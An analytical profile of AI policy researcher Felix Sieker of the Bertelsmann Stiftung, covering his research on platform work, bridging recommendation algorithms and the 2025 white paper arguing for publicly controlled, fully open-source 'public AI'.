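# Felix Sieker: career and work on public AI at the Bertelsmann Stiftung

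## Education, earlier posts and role at the Bertelsmann Stiftung

Felix Sieker works on AI policy at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation in Gütersloh, Germany. Since 2025 he and several co-authors have argued that Europe should build "public AI", meaning AI that is openly accessible, serves public goals and is under some form of public control. His earlier research was on platform companies, which run digital services that others use to trade, work or communicate.

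Sieker works on the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *reframe[Tech]*, a project on algorithms for the common good. As of late November 2026, its team page gives his title as Senior Expert AI Policy. In June 2026 the foundation's staff profile, *Dr. Felix Sieker*, still listed him as a project manager, with "AI policy and investments in AI infrastructure" as his field.

Infrastructure here mostly means compute: the chips, data centres and supporting software that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers fit a model to data during training, which is the costly stage, and then run it to answer users' requests. A good deal of the world's compute goes into foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, from translation to drafting letters in a government office. Few organisations can afford to build one, so whoever pays for the compute has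 a large say in what kind of AI exists. Investment in compute therefore matters to a foundation concerned with the common good.

### Studies and first posts

Sieker studied Sociology, Politics and Economics at Zeppelin University, a small private university on Lake Constance, and Comparative Social Policy at Oxford. In 2021 he completed a doctorate at the Hertie School, a graduate school of public policy in Berlin. He wrote his dissertation on the role platform companies play as digital technology changes work.

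He also worked as a researcher in those years. An earlier Bertelsmann Stiftung staff profile on the project's website, also titled *Dr. Felix Sieker*, lists a post as research associate in a project on the digital transformation of work but doesn't name the employer. The later profile names the Hertie School as an employer but doesn't mention a project. The two entries very probably describe the same job. Hassel and Sieker (2021) wrote about the digital economy in *Contested Terrain* while Sieker was still a doctoral candidate. His stated interests at the time were platforms, social innovation and inequality. His co-author, Anke Hassel, was professor of public policy at the Hertie School.

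While doing this research, Sieker freelanced for foundations and for the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs. The profiles do not name the foundations or describe the assignments. The ministry is responsible for German employment law, so it is an unsurprising client for someone writing a dissertation on platforms and work.

The OECD's *Felix Sieker*, a contributor profile on its AI policy site, describes his career in almost the same words as the foundation's page. It most likely derives from the same text, so it adds little independent confirmation.

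### Sherpa at the High-Tech Forum

Early in his career, Sieker was also a "Sherpa" at the High-Tech Forum, the committee that advised the German government on its High-Tech Strategy 2025, the federal plan for research and innovation. One of the plan's goals was to raise spending on research and development to 3.5 percent of gross domestic product by 2025.

According to *Soziale Innovationen*, a November 2019 Forum paper by Hassel, Prenzel and colleagues, the research ministry appointed the committee's members in 2019 for one parliamentary term, and they served without pay alongside their main jobs. The ministry also financed an office for them at the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's big applied-research organisation. The High-Tech Forum's *Recommendations for further developing the High-Tech Strategy 2025* (2021) lists 21 members by name: a state secretary from the ministry and the president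 of Fraunhofer as co-chairs, and 19 others, including the chief executive of the chemicals company BASF, several professors and the founder of a start-up.

The committee met only two or three times a year, so most of the work happened between meetings. According to the High-Tech Forum, the members first agreed on a topic and assigned it to a small team. The team drafted recommendations, drawing on workshops, interviews or outside experts if it chose, and its spokesperson presented them to the full committee. After revision, the Forum published the result as a discussion paper and invited public comments. The spokesperson then took the paper and the comments to a round table of state secretaries, the senior officials who coordinated the strategy across ministries. They could choose whether to take up the ideas in their own departments.

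In diplomacy, a sherpa is the personal representative who prepares a summit for a head of government. German advisory councils have borrowed the word. acatech's *Future Council of the Federal Chancellor*, a page about a later body of the same general type, pairs sherpas with members: Thomas Lange of Achleitner Ventures, for instance, is there "for Ann-Kristin Achleitner". If the High-Tech Forum used the term in the same way, Sieker's job was to do the preparatory work for one busy, unpaid member: reading, drafting, sitting in on workshops and coordinating with the other members' staff. The Forum's final report also suggests this, because it does not list him among the office's staff.

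None of the profiles identifies the member. Hassel seems the most likely candidate, but this is a guess. She sat on the Forum, taught at the school where Sieker was doing his doctorate, and published with him in 2021. She was also the spokesperson of the team on social innovations, one of the three interests under which Sieker then presented his work.

Her team's paper gives a fair idea of the work, whoever Sieker worked for, though it was not a unanimous decision of the Forum. The five members defined social innovations as new practices and forms of organisation that help with problems such as ageing or climate change, with or without new technology. They drew on two workshops in Berlin in 2019, one on mobility and one on social integration, each with about 30 experts. They wanted a national strategy with a single responsible office, spaces for trying out new rules and services, and a share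 for social enterprises in public purchasing, which they estimated totalled more than 300 billion euros a year. They conceded that the effects of social innovations are harder to measure than those of technical ones.

*Felix Sieker*, a speaker profile from the British civic-technology charity mySociety, describes the post as "advising on the Federal Government's innovation strategy". The committee did advise the government, but a Sherpa's role was probably to support the advisers. The Forum closed with the parliamentary term in 2021, after nine advisory papers, and its final report named resilience and technological sovereignty as one of five main themes. Sovereignty here means being able to act without depending on technology from elsewhere, a concern that has since carried over almost unchanged into European debates about AI. Nothing connects Sieker to that part of the report in particular,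 but he worked with the Forum some years before he made a similar argument about AI.

### The foundation and the company behind it

The foundation has not published the date Sieker joined. He is already listed as project manager in the photo caption on the early profile, dated 30 March 2022. Since he was still a doctoral candidate at some point in 2021, he most likely joined that year or in the first three months of 2022.

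Sieker's employer, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, is an operating foundation, which means it hires staff to run its own projects rather than funding other people's. In a 2026 job advert, *Project Manager Frühkindliche Bildung (m/w/d)*, it describes itself as one of the largest operating foundations in Europe. Unlike an academic with a research grant, Sieker writes papers there that are published under the foundation's name, as part of its programme, and are intended to influence policy.

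Reinhard Mohn, who led the media company Bertelsmann for decades, set up the Bertelsmann Stiftung in 1977 and transferred most of the company's capital to it in 1993. Together with two smaller foundations, it now holds 80.9 percent of the capital, and dividends on its shares are its main source of income. In 2023 the foundation took in 163 million euros and spent 75.6 million. Bertelsmann had revenue of about 19 billion euros in 2024, from businesses that include the book publisher Penguin Random House, the music company BMG and the broadcaster RTL Group, in which it holds a controlling stake.

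The shares give the foundation no votes, so it does not run the company, but members of the Mohn family hold posts in both. Brigitte Mohn chairs the foundation's executive board and sits on the company's supervisory board. Her brother Christoph Mohn chairs that supervisory board and is a trustee of the foundation.

The foundation's main source of income is the media group Bertelsmann, which is a reason to read its work on technology with a little care. Publishers and broadcasters compete with the large American platforms for advertising and dispute AI developers' use of copyrighted text and music, so the foundation's warnings about the power of a few technology companies suit the group's interests. This does not show that the company steers the research, and an AI model that anyone may use and adapt would not obviously benefit a media group.

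In June 2026 the foundation named Andreas Pinkwart, a former economics and digital minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, to the executive board above the programme (Die Zeit, *Andreas Pinkwart wird Vorstand der Bertelsmann Stiftung*, 2026). In November the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) announced that Matthias Meis will join the board in July 2027 and take over the duties of Wilhelm-Friedrich Uhr, who leaves at the end of 2027.

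### From "Ethics of Algorithms" to AI as infrastructure

Sieker's section of the Bertelsmann Stiftung is called both "Digitalization and the Common Good" and reframe[Tech]. The first was originally a programme, and the second a project within it. On its current page for "Digitalization and the Common Good", the foundation calls that a project too, and lists the same eleven people as on the reframe[Tech] page. In practice they are now one team, under the director Kirsten Witte.

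The team's history goes back to 2017, when the foundation started a project called "Ethics of Algorithms". Its successor was reframe[Tech], which Julia Gundlach and Lajla Fetic introduced in an article that the Bertelsmann Stiftung dates to September 2022, some months after Sieker's photograph. They explained the change by saying that organisations were still disregarding the risks of algorithms in practice and that, in the foundation's view, companies were developing key technologies almost entirely for profit and efficiency, which left their public uses unexplored. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *reframe[Tech]* lists the new project's two priorities for its first three years as "Mitigating Algorithmic Risks" and "Harnessing Potential for the Common Good".

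Sieker's first job fell under the second priority. According to the early profile, he worked mainly on making the benefits of automated decision systems for the common good more visible. These systems are programs that make or prepare decisions about people. His colleagues favored modest examples. In the bidt interview *Do we need more artificial intelligence oriented towards the common good?*, Gundlach cited the algorithm that has allocated daycare places in Steinfurt since 2017 and Ina, a chatbot that answers questions in easy-to-understand language for people who have difficulty reading.

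She also admitted that the team had found very few such cases, partly because it counted only systems that public bodies or civil society had both developed and put to use. Roland Stürz of bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, thought this too narrow, arguing that software that detects cancer serves the common good even when a company sells it for profit. Gundlach answered that this depends, for example, on whether a hospital uses the time saved to treat patients better or to cut staff. Stürz has a point that the benefits do not depend on who owns the program. But a test based on benefits alone does not cover who may later change the system or switch it off, which is a major focus of the later work on public AI.

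Visibility was a sensible aim at the time. In the foundation's 2022 survey, 60 percent of respondents said they had at least a rough knowledge of algorithms, up from 41 percent in 2018, but more than 40 percent had no clear opinion on whether the opportunities outweighed the risks.

Sieker's current job addresses a different problem. A town can run a program for daycare places without owning a data centre, but it cannot build a foundation model. If it wants to use one, it usually has to take what a handful of companies offer, on their terms. Spending on compute and open models might reduce this dependence, but better publicity for good examples would not.

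Sieker and his colleagues made this shift in stages. In January 2024 he was writing about recommendation algorithms and online debate, a subject closer to his earlier research on platforms. In July of that year Gundlach and Martin Hullin presented a revised strategy for the whole project, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Political decision-makers*. The programme now has four modules, on data, AI, platforms and digital policy. The AI module's tasks are to help public administration and the social sector judge AI for themselves, and to develop AI as "digital public infrastructure", with models that are transparent, controllable and ideally open.

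The Bertelsmann Stiftung does not publish which of its staff belong to which module, but the second task is close to what Sieker does. He was the foundation's contact for its 2025 white paper on public AI, and the foundation lists a policy brief on the very large AI data centres that the EU plans to build among the programme's recent output.

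## Research on platform companies and online debate

Sieker's research on platform companies dealt first with how they change work and later with how their algorithms shape public debate.

### How platforms change work

Sieker defended the dissertation, "Disruption or continuation? The role of platforms in transforming work", on 26 August 2021, according to *Defences*, the Hertie School's list of its doctoral examinations. The committee included Anke Hassel, Christian Ibsen of the University of Copenhagen, Markus Helfen of the Freie Universität Berlin and Didem Özkiziltan of the Hertie School.

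A year later, in *Platform work and access to social protection across major European countries*, Sieker (2022) leaned towards seeing platform work as a continuation of earlier trends. He wrote that companies had been outsourcing and subcontracting more of their work since the 1980s. This had replaced careers with jobs, and platforms were now breaking those jobs into tasks. He also noted that in most countries only 1 to 2 percent of adults earned at least half their income through platforms.

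That figure may understate the effect. *The platform effect*, a 2022 article by Hassel and Sieker, argues that platform companies also change work at ordinary firms. When they enter a service industry, they put established providers under pressure and promote the use of independent contractors, who are self-employed and paid by the task. The article examines Amazon's logistics business in the United States, Germany and Britain. Its keywords include the German microcensus, a large official household survey, for 2010 and 2018, so the German part presumably compares the workforce in those two years.

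Hassel and Sieker found that the employment contract, as a legal institution, had kept independent contracting from becoming the preferred model. Labour relations at the older firms and access to welfare also limited Amazon's influence. When they presented a draft at an online workshop, described in the Hertie School's *How have platform firms affected work around the world*, they named Amazon's shortage of workers and its need to keep up the quality of its service as more practical limits.

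They also described a paradox in which universal welfare, combined with liberal employment law, makes it easier for precarious work to spread. They presumably had Britain in mind, since the United States has no universal health cover. A British courier can use the National Health Service with or without an employer, and so loses less by being self-employed than an American would.

The finding about contracts is limited because a company can respect the contract and still avoid being the employer. *Amazon's Last Mile*, a pamphlet from the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Left party, describes how Amazon hands parcels to subcontractors, who compete with one another and pass the pressure on to their drivers. It cites a German case study that found excessive hours and pay below the legal minimum. The foundation has a political interest in the subject, but the pamphlet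 acknowledges that Amazon did not invent subcontracting in parcel delivery, which makes it harder to tell how much of the change, if any, is due to platforms.

European law is also weak on subcontracting. According to *The Regulatory Implications of Subcontracting Practices*, the EU's 2024 directive on platform work deals mainly with false self-employment and the transparency of algorithmic management. It covers subcontracting only briefly, in an article that requires member states to take "appropriate measures" so that people who work through an intermediary have the same protection as those with a direct contract. Member states had until the end of 2026 to write the directive into national law.

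### Who protects the self-employed

In his own 2022 article, written with a grant from the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs, Sieker examined why countries react so differently to platform work. He hypothesized that the welfare state partly explains the difference. Where self-employed people already have access to most social protection, a courier without an employment contract is a smaller problem for the government, and unions and companies can negotiate. Where they have little access, the courier's legal status matters much more, and the dispute goes to court or parliament.

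To test this, Sieker built an index for ten countries. He scored how much access the self-employed have to nine kinds of social protection, including health care, pensions and unemployment benefits: 1 for full access, 0.66 for partial to full, 0.33 for partial to none and 0 for none. Each country's index score is the average of the nine. Germany gets 1 for health care, social assistance and family benefits, 0.66 for sickness and maternity benefits, 0.33 for pensions and invalidity, and 0 for unemployment and accidents at work, which gives it an index score of 0.55.

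He then reviewed court cases, collective agreements and legislation on platform work in each country.

| Country | Access index | Response to platform work |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.96 | Collective agreements |
| Austria | 0.89 | Collective agreement for bike couriers |
| Finland | 0.89 | No agreements, lawsuits on status or bills |
| Denmark | 0.85 | Collective agreements |
| Norway | 0.74 | Collective agreement at Foodora |
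| France | 0.73 | Lawsuits and two laws |
| Italy | 0.70 | Lawsuits and legislation |
| United Kingdom | 0.66 | Lawsuits |
| Germany | 0.55 | First lawsuits and a ministry proposal |
| Netherlands | 0.48 | Lawsuits |

The cases at the two ends of the pattern fit the hypothesis well. In Denmark, the cleaning platform Hilfr signed a union agreement that raised pay and let workers choose whether to become employees. In the Netherlands, an appeal court confirmed in 2021 that Deliveroo couriers were employees. Germany's labour ministry proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that a platform would have to disprove an employment relationship once workers showed evidence of one.

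Sieker acknowledged a problem in the middle of the table, where Norway, France and Italy offer nearly the same access but reacted very differently. The gap between Norway and France is even smaller than it looks, since France's nine scores average 0.739 and Norway's 0.740. Something other than access must explain why a Norwegian union negotiated while French riders sued. The obvious candidates are strong unions and a habit of bargaining, which the Nordic countries and Austria have long had. With ten countries, the index cannot separate the effects of welfare and unions. Sieker called the evidence "preliminary and tentative", which seems right.

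The two articles from 2022 are also slightly in tension. In one, wide access to welfare is associated with calm negotiation, while in the other, universal welfare helps precarious work spread. Both can be true if the outcome depends on who sets the terms once the state has covered the basic risks. A Danish union can bargain for better pay, but a worker in a country with weak unions and permissive law may get only flexibility.

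Later research supports the general idea that welfare matters here. In *How welfare states influence online platform work in Europe*, Chueri and Törnberg (2025) argue that national welfare institutions shape who takes part in online platform work, whereas the usual view is that low wages decide this. Their argument is about participation, so it does not settle why governments respond as they do.

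Sieker's interest in platforms extended beyond employment. In the 2021 paper *Contested Terrain*, Hassel and Sieker distinguished sectoral platforms from infrastructure platforms. They argued that big technology companies dominate the digital economy because they provide and control its infrastructure, but that other business models and rules were possible. They named three "battlefields": the regulation of infrastructure platforms, labour standards and the choice of a growth path.

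### Making online debate less divisive

In January 2024 the Bertelsmann Stiftung released Sieker's interactive web publication *Bridge-building instead of polarization*. He argued that the major platforms' recommendation algorithms play a significant part in polarising debate because they spread sensational and divisive content, and that different algorithms could improve the debate.

About ten weeks later, Sieker attended a meeting in New York about what large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might do for public debate. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas et al., 2024) grew out of that meeting. Sieker's staff page at the Bertelsmann Stiftung dates the paper to 13 December 2024. He is one of its 27 authors, who are listed alphabetically after the lead author, Beth Goldberg of Google's Jigsaw unit, so his place in the list doesn't indicate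 how much he wrote. Seven of the authors worked at Jigsaw or Google DeepMind and one at Reddit. They had inside knowledge of the systems, but their employers had a stake in the recommendations.

The paper makes four proposals. The one on collective dialogue builds on tools such as Polis, in which people write short statements and vote on other people's. The software groups participants who vote alike and picks out statements that several groups support. Some of these exercises have drawn tens of thousands of people and millions of votes, and analysing the results of one usually takes dozens of hours of skilled work. Language models could translate the statements, help organisers word their questions and summarise the results, but they could also misstate minority views. Goldberg and colleagues are even more wary of using models to fill in votes that people did not cast, and they insist that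 a summary of opinions cannot replace people exchanging reasons.

Their proposal on moderation concerns the volunteers who run groups on sites such as Reddit and Facebook. Many burn out, and platforms have cut back their support. In 2023 Reddit ended free access to the interface that many moderators' tools relied on. It then replaced moderators who had closed their groups in protest and refused to reopen them. Under the proposal, AI could sort complaints, explain why a post was removed and turn a group's rules into filters, while humans would keep making the hard decisions. They cite a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 did worse than chance at moderating groups that require expert knowledge, though that model is now several generations old.

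Proof of humanity means showing that a person, not a program, is behind an account. The authors think the old picture puzzles no longer work, because AI can solve them. One replacement is a "personhood credential", which a government or other trusted body issues once. The holder can then use cryptography to prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. Anyone who cannot get a credential would be at a disadvantage, and a single issuer would gain a great deal of power. Credentials also would not stop real people from lying.

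The remaining proposal, bridging, is closest to Sieker's January 2024 piece. A bridging system ranks content by whether people who usually disagree both approve of it. Suppose two camps of 100 people each see two posts. Post A gets 90 likes in one camp and 10 in the other, while post B gets 45 in each. A ranking by total likes puts A ahead, 100 to 90. A simple bridging system might instead multiply the two approval rates, which gives the chance that two people drawn at random, one from each camp, both like the post. A scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B scores 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, so B ranks first.

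The incentives change as well. If A gets likes from the last ten people in the friendly camp, its score rises only to 0.10. Ten more likes from the other camp would double the current score to 0.18.

Real platforms have no lists of who belongs to which camp, so they have to infer it. Facebook's parent company, Meta, used a model that turns each user's contacts and past activity into a string of numbers, then compared the strings to see how alike two users were. Community Notes, the feature on X that lets users add context to misleading posts, uses ratings of the notes. Its algorithm looks for the main division among raters, whatever it is. It then separates the effect of shared viewpoint on each note's ratings from the note's general helpfulness, and X shows the notes that score well on helpfulness. Jigsaw has tried a third method, which scores the text of a comment for qualities such as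 curiosity or reasoned argument and needs no data about users.

The evidence is encouraging but narrow. In 2021 Meta began to favour comments that drew positive reactions from dissimilar users. In its internal experiments, there was less polarising content, fewer views of bullying comments and fewer breaches of its rules. Views of comments rose by 0.69 percent, so the company didn't lose attention, at least in this case. On Community Notes, notes chosen by the bridging method were more persuasive and were found helpful by more people than those chosen by average rating or by a large majority vote.

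These tests mostly measured the quality of content. It is harder to tell whether the opposing camps came to dislike each other less, and the authors say that broad attitudes are difficult to shift by changing an algorithm. But they cite 2024 research, partly by their own co-authors, in which ranking constructive and curious comments higher increased understanding and reduced hostility between partisans. All of this evidence predates 2025, and much of it comes from companies testing their own products.

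The main objection is that a debate doesn't always need agreement. If post A in the example were a minority's report of discrimination that the other camp has never experienced and doesn't believe, the bridging score would rank it below a pleasant post that offends nobody. Goldberg and colleagues accept that bridging can work against the "constructive conflict and disagreement that are essential to democracy", and that it may reward bland content or people who fake curiosity to climb the ranking. They recommend being open about how the ranking works and using a mix of signals. A mix would make the system harder to game, but on the large platforms the company would still decide how much agreement should count.

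## The 2025 white paper and its definition of public AI

*Public AI*, a 74-page white paper by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, argues that governments should keep at least one fully open-source AI model close to the level of the best commercial ones. The Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned the paper through reframe[Tech] and published it on 20 May 2025.

Sieker's co-authors were Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a think tank that supported the paper; Lea Gimpel of the Digital Public Goods Alliance; and Cailean Osborne. The paper gives Osborne's affiliation as the Oxford Internet Institute, but Open Future's page, *White Paper on Public AI*, gives it as the Linux Foundation, which hosts one of the projects the paper rates. Eighteen people reviewed the draft, including staff of Hugging Face and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The paper also rates the work of both organizations, so some reviewers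 had a stake in the result.

### Why open weights are not enough

The white paper's argument starts from the "AI stack", which describes AI as layers that depend on one another. Compute is at the bottom, followed by data and then models. Applications such as chatbots are at the top, but the white paper mostly leaves them out.

A few firms dominate almost every part of the compute layer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and each machine costs about 350 million euros. TSMC of Taiwan had 90 percent of the market for advanced logic chips in 2024. Nvidia supplies most of the chips for AI, and its programming software, CUDA, runs only on Nvidia hardware, which makes it hard to switch. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of computing power. By one estimate cited in the white paper, these three also supplied two thirds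 of the 27 billion dollars that AI startups raised in 2023, and much of the money came back to them as payment for cloud services.

At the data layer, companies that own large online platforms can train models on what their users write and post. The white paper's focus on who controls the infrastructure is similar to that of Hassel and Sieker's 2021 paper on the digital economy.

Sieker and colleagues conclude that this concentration weakens public oversight. Outsiders can't examine how the leading models were made, and the models tend to reflect their makers' incentives. These problems alone don't show that governments need their own models, since governments could regulate the companies instead. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue that regulation can curb harmful behaviour but does little to guarantee access, in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, a position paper that cites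 the white paper.

An open-weight model seems like an easier solution. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone with enough compute can run and adapt it. This access is very useful. Within a week of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing its R1 model, users had shared more than 500 derivative versions.

But the parameters do not show what data the model learned from. Without the data and the training code, nobody outside the company can reproduce the model or trace a bias to its source. The company can also stop publishing parameters. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 will be the last of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Sieker said in an interview for Plantera's *What Public AI can contribute to the future of AI-enabled public services* that the only leading open models European administrations can rely on are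 Chinese.

A fully open-source model comes with its parameters, code, training data and documentation, all under open licences. Very few strong models meet this standard. The white paper's main example is OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The paper argues that the market will not reliably supply such models, so governments should.

### Attributes, functions and control

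The white paper takes its test of what counts as public from earlier work on digital infrastructure. Researchers at University College London, including the economist Mariana Mazzucato, described public attributes and public functions. Open Future added public ownership, which the white paper broadens to public control.

AI has public attributes if people can access it, inspect it and connect it to other systems. It has public functions if it contributes to public goals, such as research or civic participation, and does not merely duplicate products on the market. It is under public control if the public governs, funds or produces it.

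Public attributes are not sufficient because a company can use an open model for purely private ends. Public functions are not sufficient either, because a closed, private system can serve a public goal. For example, the cancer-detection software that Stürz discussed with Gundlach has a public function even if a company owns it and nobody else may inspect it. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023), an early paper on public AI, had already pointed out that the same model with the same weights could be public, private or open-source.

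Control is the hardest criterion to define. Following Mazzucato, who thinks the state should shape markets as well as repair them, Sieker and colleagues want governments to "orchestrate" the work of companies, universities and civil society, but don't think a government has to own or build the infrastructure itself. This is realistic, but it makes the criterion rather easy to meet, since public funding counts as control even though a grant with few conditions gives the public little say.

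The white paper also applies the criterion unevenly. It calls public control the "minimum necessary condition" for digital infrastructure to be public, but accepts weak forms of publicness that require only public attributes and some public functions.

### Three earlier proposals

The phrase "public AI" is older than the 2025 white paper. In its 2024 *Public AI White Paper*, the Public AI Network, a group of researchers and advocates, credits the phrase to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. The Network called for affordable access to AI for everyone, accountability to citizens, and "permanent public goods" that private interests cannot later close off.

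In September 2024 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, proposed a varied ecosystem of public-interest projects so that neither large companies nor national governments could decide AI's future alone. That month the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a centre at Vanderbilt University in the United States, argued on national security grounds that the state should fund, own and operate a complete AI stack and regulate the dominant companies like public utilities. These companies would have to serve all customers on equal terms, and some would no longer be allowed to control several layers of the stack at once.

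Sieker and colleagues fit all three proposals into their own scheme a little too neatly. For instance, they classify Mozilla's "public use" as public control, although it means prioritizing applications in the public interest, which sounds like a function. The proposals differ most on the role of the state. Vanderbilt wants the state to be an owner, Mozilla wants to limit its power, and the white paper makes it a coordinator.

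### Six levels of publicness

Few AI projects fully meet all three criteria, so the authors use a six-level scale, the "gradient of publicness". They adapted the idea from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who had described the release of AI models as a range from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | What it covers | Example | Attributes | Functions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial components with public attributes | PyTorch, software for training models | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
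| 2 | Commercial infrastructure with public attributes and functions | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3 | Public computing infrastructure | EU AI Factories, partly public supercomputing centres | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 4 | Public provision of components | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of voice recordings | High | Moderate to high | High |
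| 5 | Full stack on commercial compute | OLMo | High | Moderate to high | Low, at least for compute |
| 6 | Full stack | Alia, a Spanish public language model | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The order of the levels does not follow from their ratings. If low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, with half points in between, Level 4 comes first with 8.5 points. Level 6 gets 8, Level 5 gets 6.5, and Levels 1 and 2 get 6 each. Level 5 ranks above Level 4 only because it covers the whole stack. The white paper says that full-stack projects matter more than isolated components, but it does not list coverage as a criterion. A ministry that used the scale to compare an open dataset with an open model would therefore be comparing their scope as well as their publicness.

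OLMo is at Level 5 in the chapter on the gradient because the Allen Institute trains it on Google's computers and offers it through Google's cloud. But in the next chapter, the OLMo released in 2024 is an example of what public compute can do, because the institute trained it on LUMI, a European supercomputer. The two passages very probably refer to different versions. If so, a model's level can change from one version to the next.

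The LUMI version would be closer to Level 6, but might not reach it. The authors describe the European supercomputing programme as only "semi-public", since some of its money is private. They also say that public supercomputers are generally not available for running models after training. Even Alia, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained on its own machine, probably does not meet the Level 6 requirement of being "free from commercial dependencies". The authors concede elsewhere that even massive public investment in data centres would still leave a country reliant on Nvidia's chips.

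The scale is more useful for finding weak points than for ranking projects. Sieker told Plantera that a government could map all its AI projects to see where it depends most on private suppliers, and then decide where that dependence matters. He said that defence and health care need public compute, and added that "not everything has to be fully public".

### Compute, data and models

The white paper's recommendations follow the three layers of the stack. On compute, Sieker and colleagues want public supercomputers to support fully open projects and universities, with conditions attached to the computing time. They also want governments to find out who needs computing power, and how much, before building more capacity. They think most public investment adds capacity for its own sake.

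The data pathway depends more on rules than on hardware. The white paper calls for public bodies to produce good datasets that anyone may use. For sensitive material it proposes "public data commons", in which a trusted institution decides who gets access and on what terms. One of its examples is Te Hiku Media, which looks after Māori language data. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the demand for fully open-source models, which must come with their training data, because data that only approved users may see cannot be published. Developers would have to leave the most sensitive data out of a model or accept that the model is less than fully open.

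One part of the model pathway is a "capstone model", which the authors define as a permanently open, democratically governed model intended to stay at or near the frontier of capability. The other is small models for particular languages or tasks, such as SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages.

Distillation connects the two. A large "teacher" model answers many questions, and developers train a smaller "student" model to reproduce the answers. DeepSeek used R1, which has 671 billion parameters, to produce models with 1.5 to 70 billion. A capstone model could be the teacher for many public projects that can't afford to train a large model themselves.

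The white paper says that open-source standards matter more than the capstone model's country of origin. This makes the proposal more modest than it sounds, because a European government could in principle help sustain an American model such as OLMo instead of starting its own.

The white paper also calls for public money to train people and to maintain open software, which is relatively cheap. France, for example, committed 32 million euros to a programme that includes scikit-learn, a machine-learning library downloaded up to three million times a day. A public institution, or a network of them, would coordinate this work. The paper mentions proposals modelled on the BBC, the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus, but does not choose among them.

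### Cost, control and safety

A publicly funded model could be out of date soon after its release. Sieker and his colleagues accept this and suggest also investing in small models and skilled people, because these keep some of their value when the technology changes. That is sensible, but it supports the other parts of the programme rather than the capstone model, which fails by its own definition if it falls well behind the frontier.

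The white paper treats AI as a "normal technology" and warns governments against joining a race with commercial labs, but it also says that developing a state-of-the-art model takes computing power comparable to that of the major labs. It reports that spending on training runs has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that continued, a government would need almost 16 times its original budget after three years to stay near the frontier.

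Existing public projects are far from this scale. Tan and colleagues report that OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has access to more than 10 million GPU hours, meaning hours of work by a single AI chip. Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 200,000 chips at the end of 2024, according to the white paper, and could supply 10 million hours in about two days. The comparison is rough because the chips are not identical.

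The white paper says that a public strategy must also pay for running the model, and cites an estimate that ChatGPT cost up to 700,000 dollars a day to run in 2023. But it explicitly leaves the economics of deployment aside because they depend on local conditions. That is a serious gap in a paper written for policymakers and funders, who would want at least a rough price for the central proposal.

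Mozilla had warned that public AI could become too dependent on governments. Sieker and colleagues respond that Mozilla offers no concrete way to reduce the existing dependence on companies, and they propose managing data, software and models as commons, with shared oversight. An open licence gives some protection, since a government cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, but the government can still cut the budget for the next one. Tan and colleagues point to CERN and the web standards body W3C as public-interest institutions that have resisted capture, though neither has had to keep up with competitors as rich as the AI companies.

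The white paper says least about the safety of open release. It notes that early debates focused on the risks and that support for open models has grown since, and it recommends funding open safety research and testing tools. Growing support does not show that the risks are small. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 finding that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

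A capstone model might add little to this danger if equally capable open-weight models are already available, and its published training data would help researchers study the model. If it reached the frontier, however, it would give everyone abilities that companies had previously restricted, and nobody could withdraw it. The authors don't say who would decide that a model was too dangerous to release.

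### The gap in 2026 and the paper's reception

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In cyber capabilities, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen.

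None of these figures covers fully open-source models separately. These models also have published weights, so the best of them cannot be ahead of the best open-weight model and must trail by at least four months on Epoch AI's index. The gap is probably much larger. Tan and colleagues call the quality of OpenEuroLLM's models "still unremarkable" next to open-weight families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Few people use fully open models, either. In late January 2026, a small OLMo 3 model had about 170,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 6 million for a Llama model of similar size.

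Public compute has produced some successes. The non-profit LAION trained its models on public supercomputers, and one of them, CLAP, which links sounds to text, had 14 million monthly downloads. But CLAP is specialised and much smaller than a frontier language model, so it is better evidence for targeted projects than for a capstone.

The white paper's reception has been friendly and fairly quiet. More than 50 people attended the online launch, according to Open Future's *Online Event on Public AI* (2025). Renata Ávila of the Open Knowledge Foundation said taxpayers would need a compelling story about public AI, and compared it to the spread of public education. The other two guests, Luca Cominassi and Albert Cañigueral of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, wanted public administrations to be early adopters. Both had reviewed the paper before publication.

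At least one official body, the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union, has cited the white paper. Its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites the paper to support the claim that citizen assemblies, oversight boards and similar bodies help AI reflect the needs of society. This is a minor use of the paper, which is mostly about infrastructure and funding. The paper does not appear to have drawn any published criticism, which may be due to limited attention as much as to agreement.

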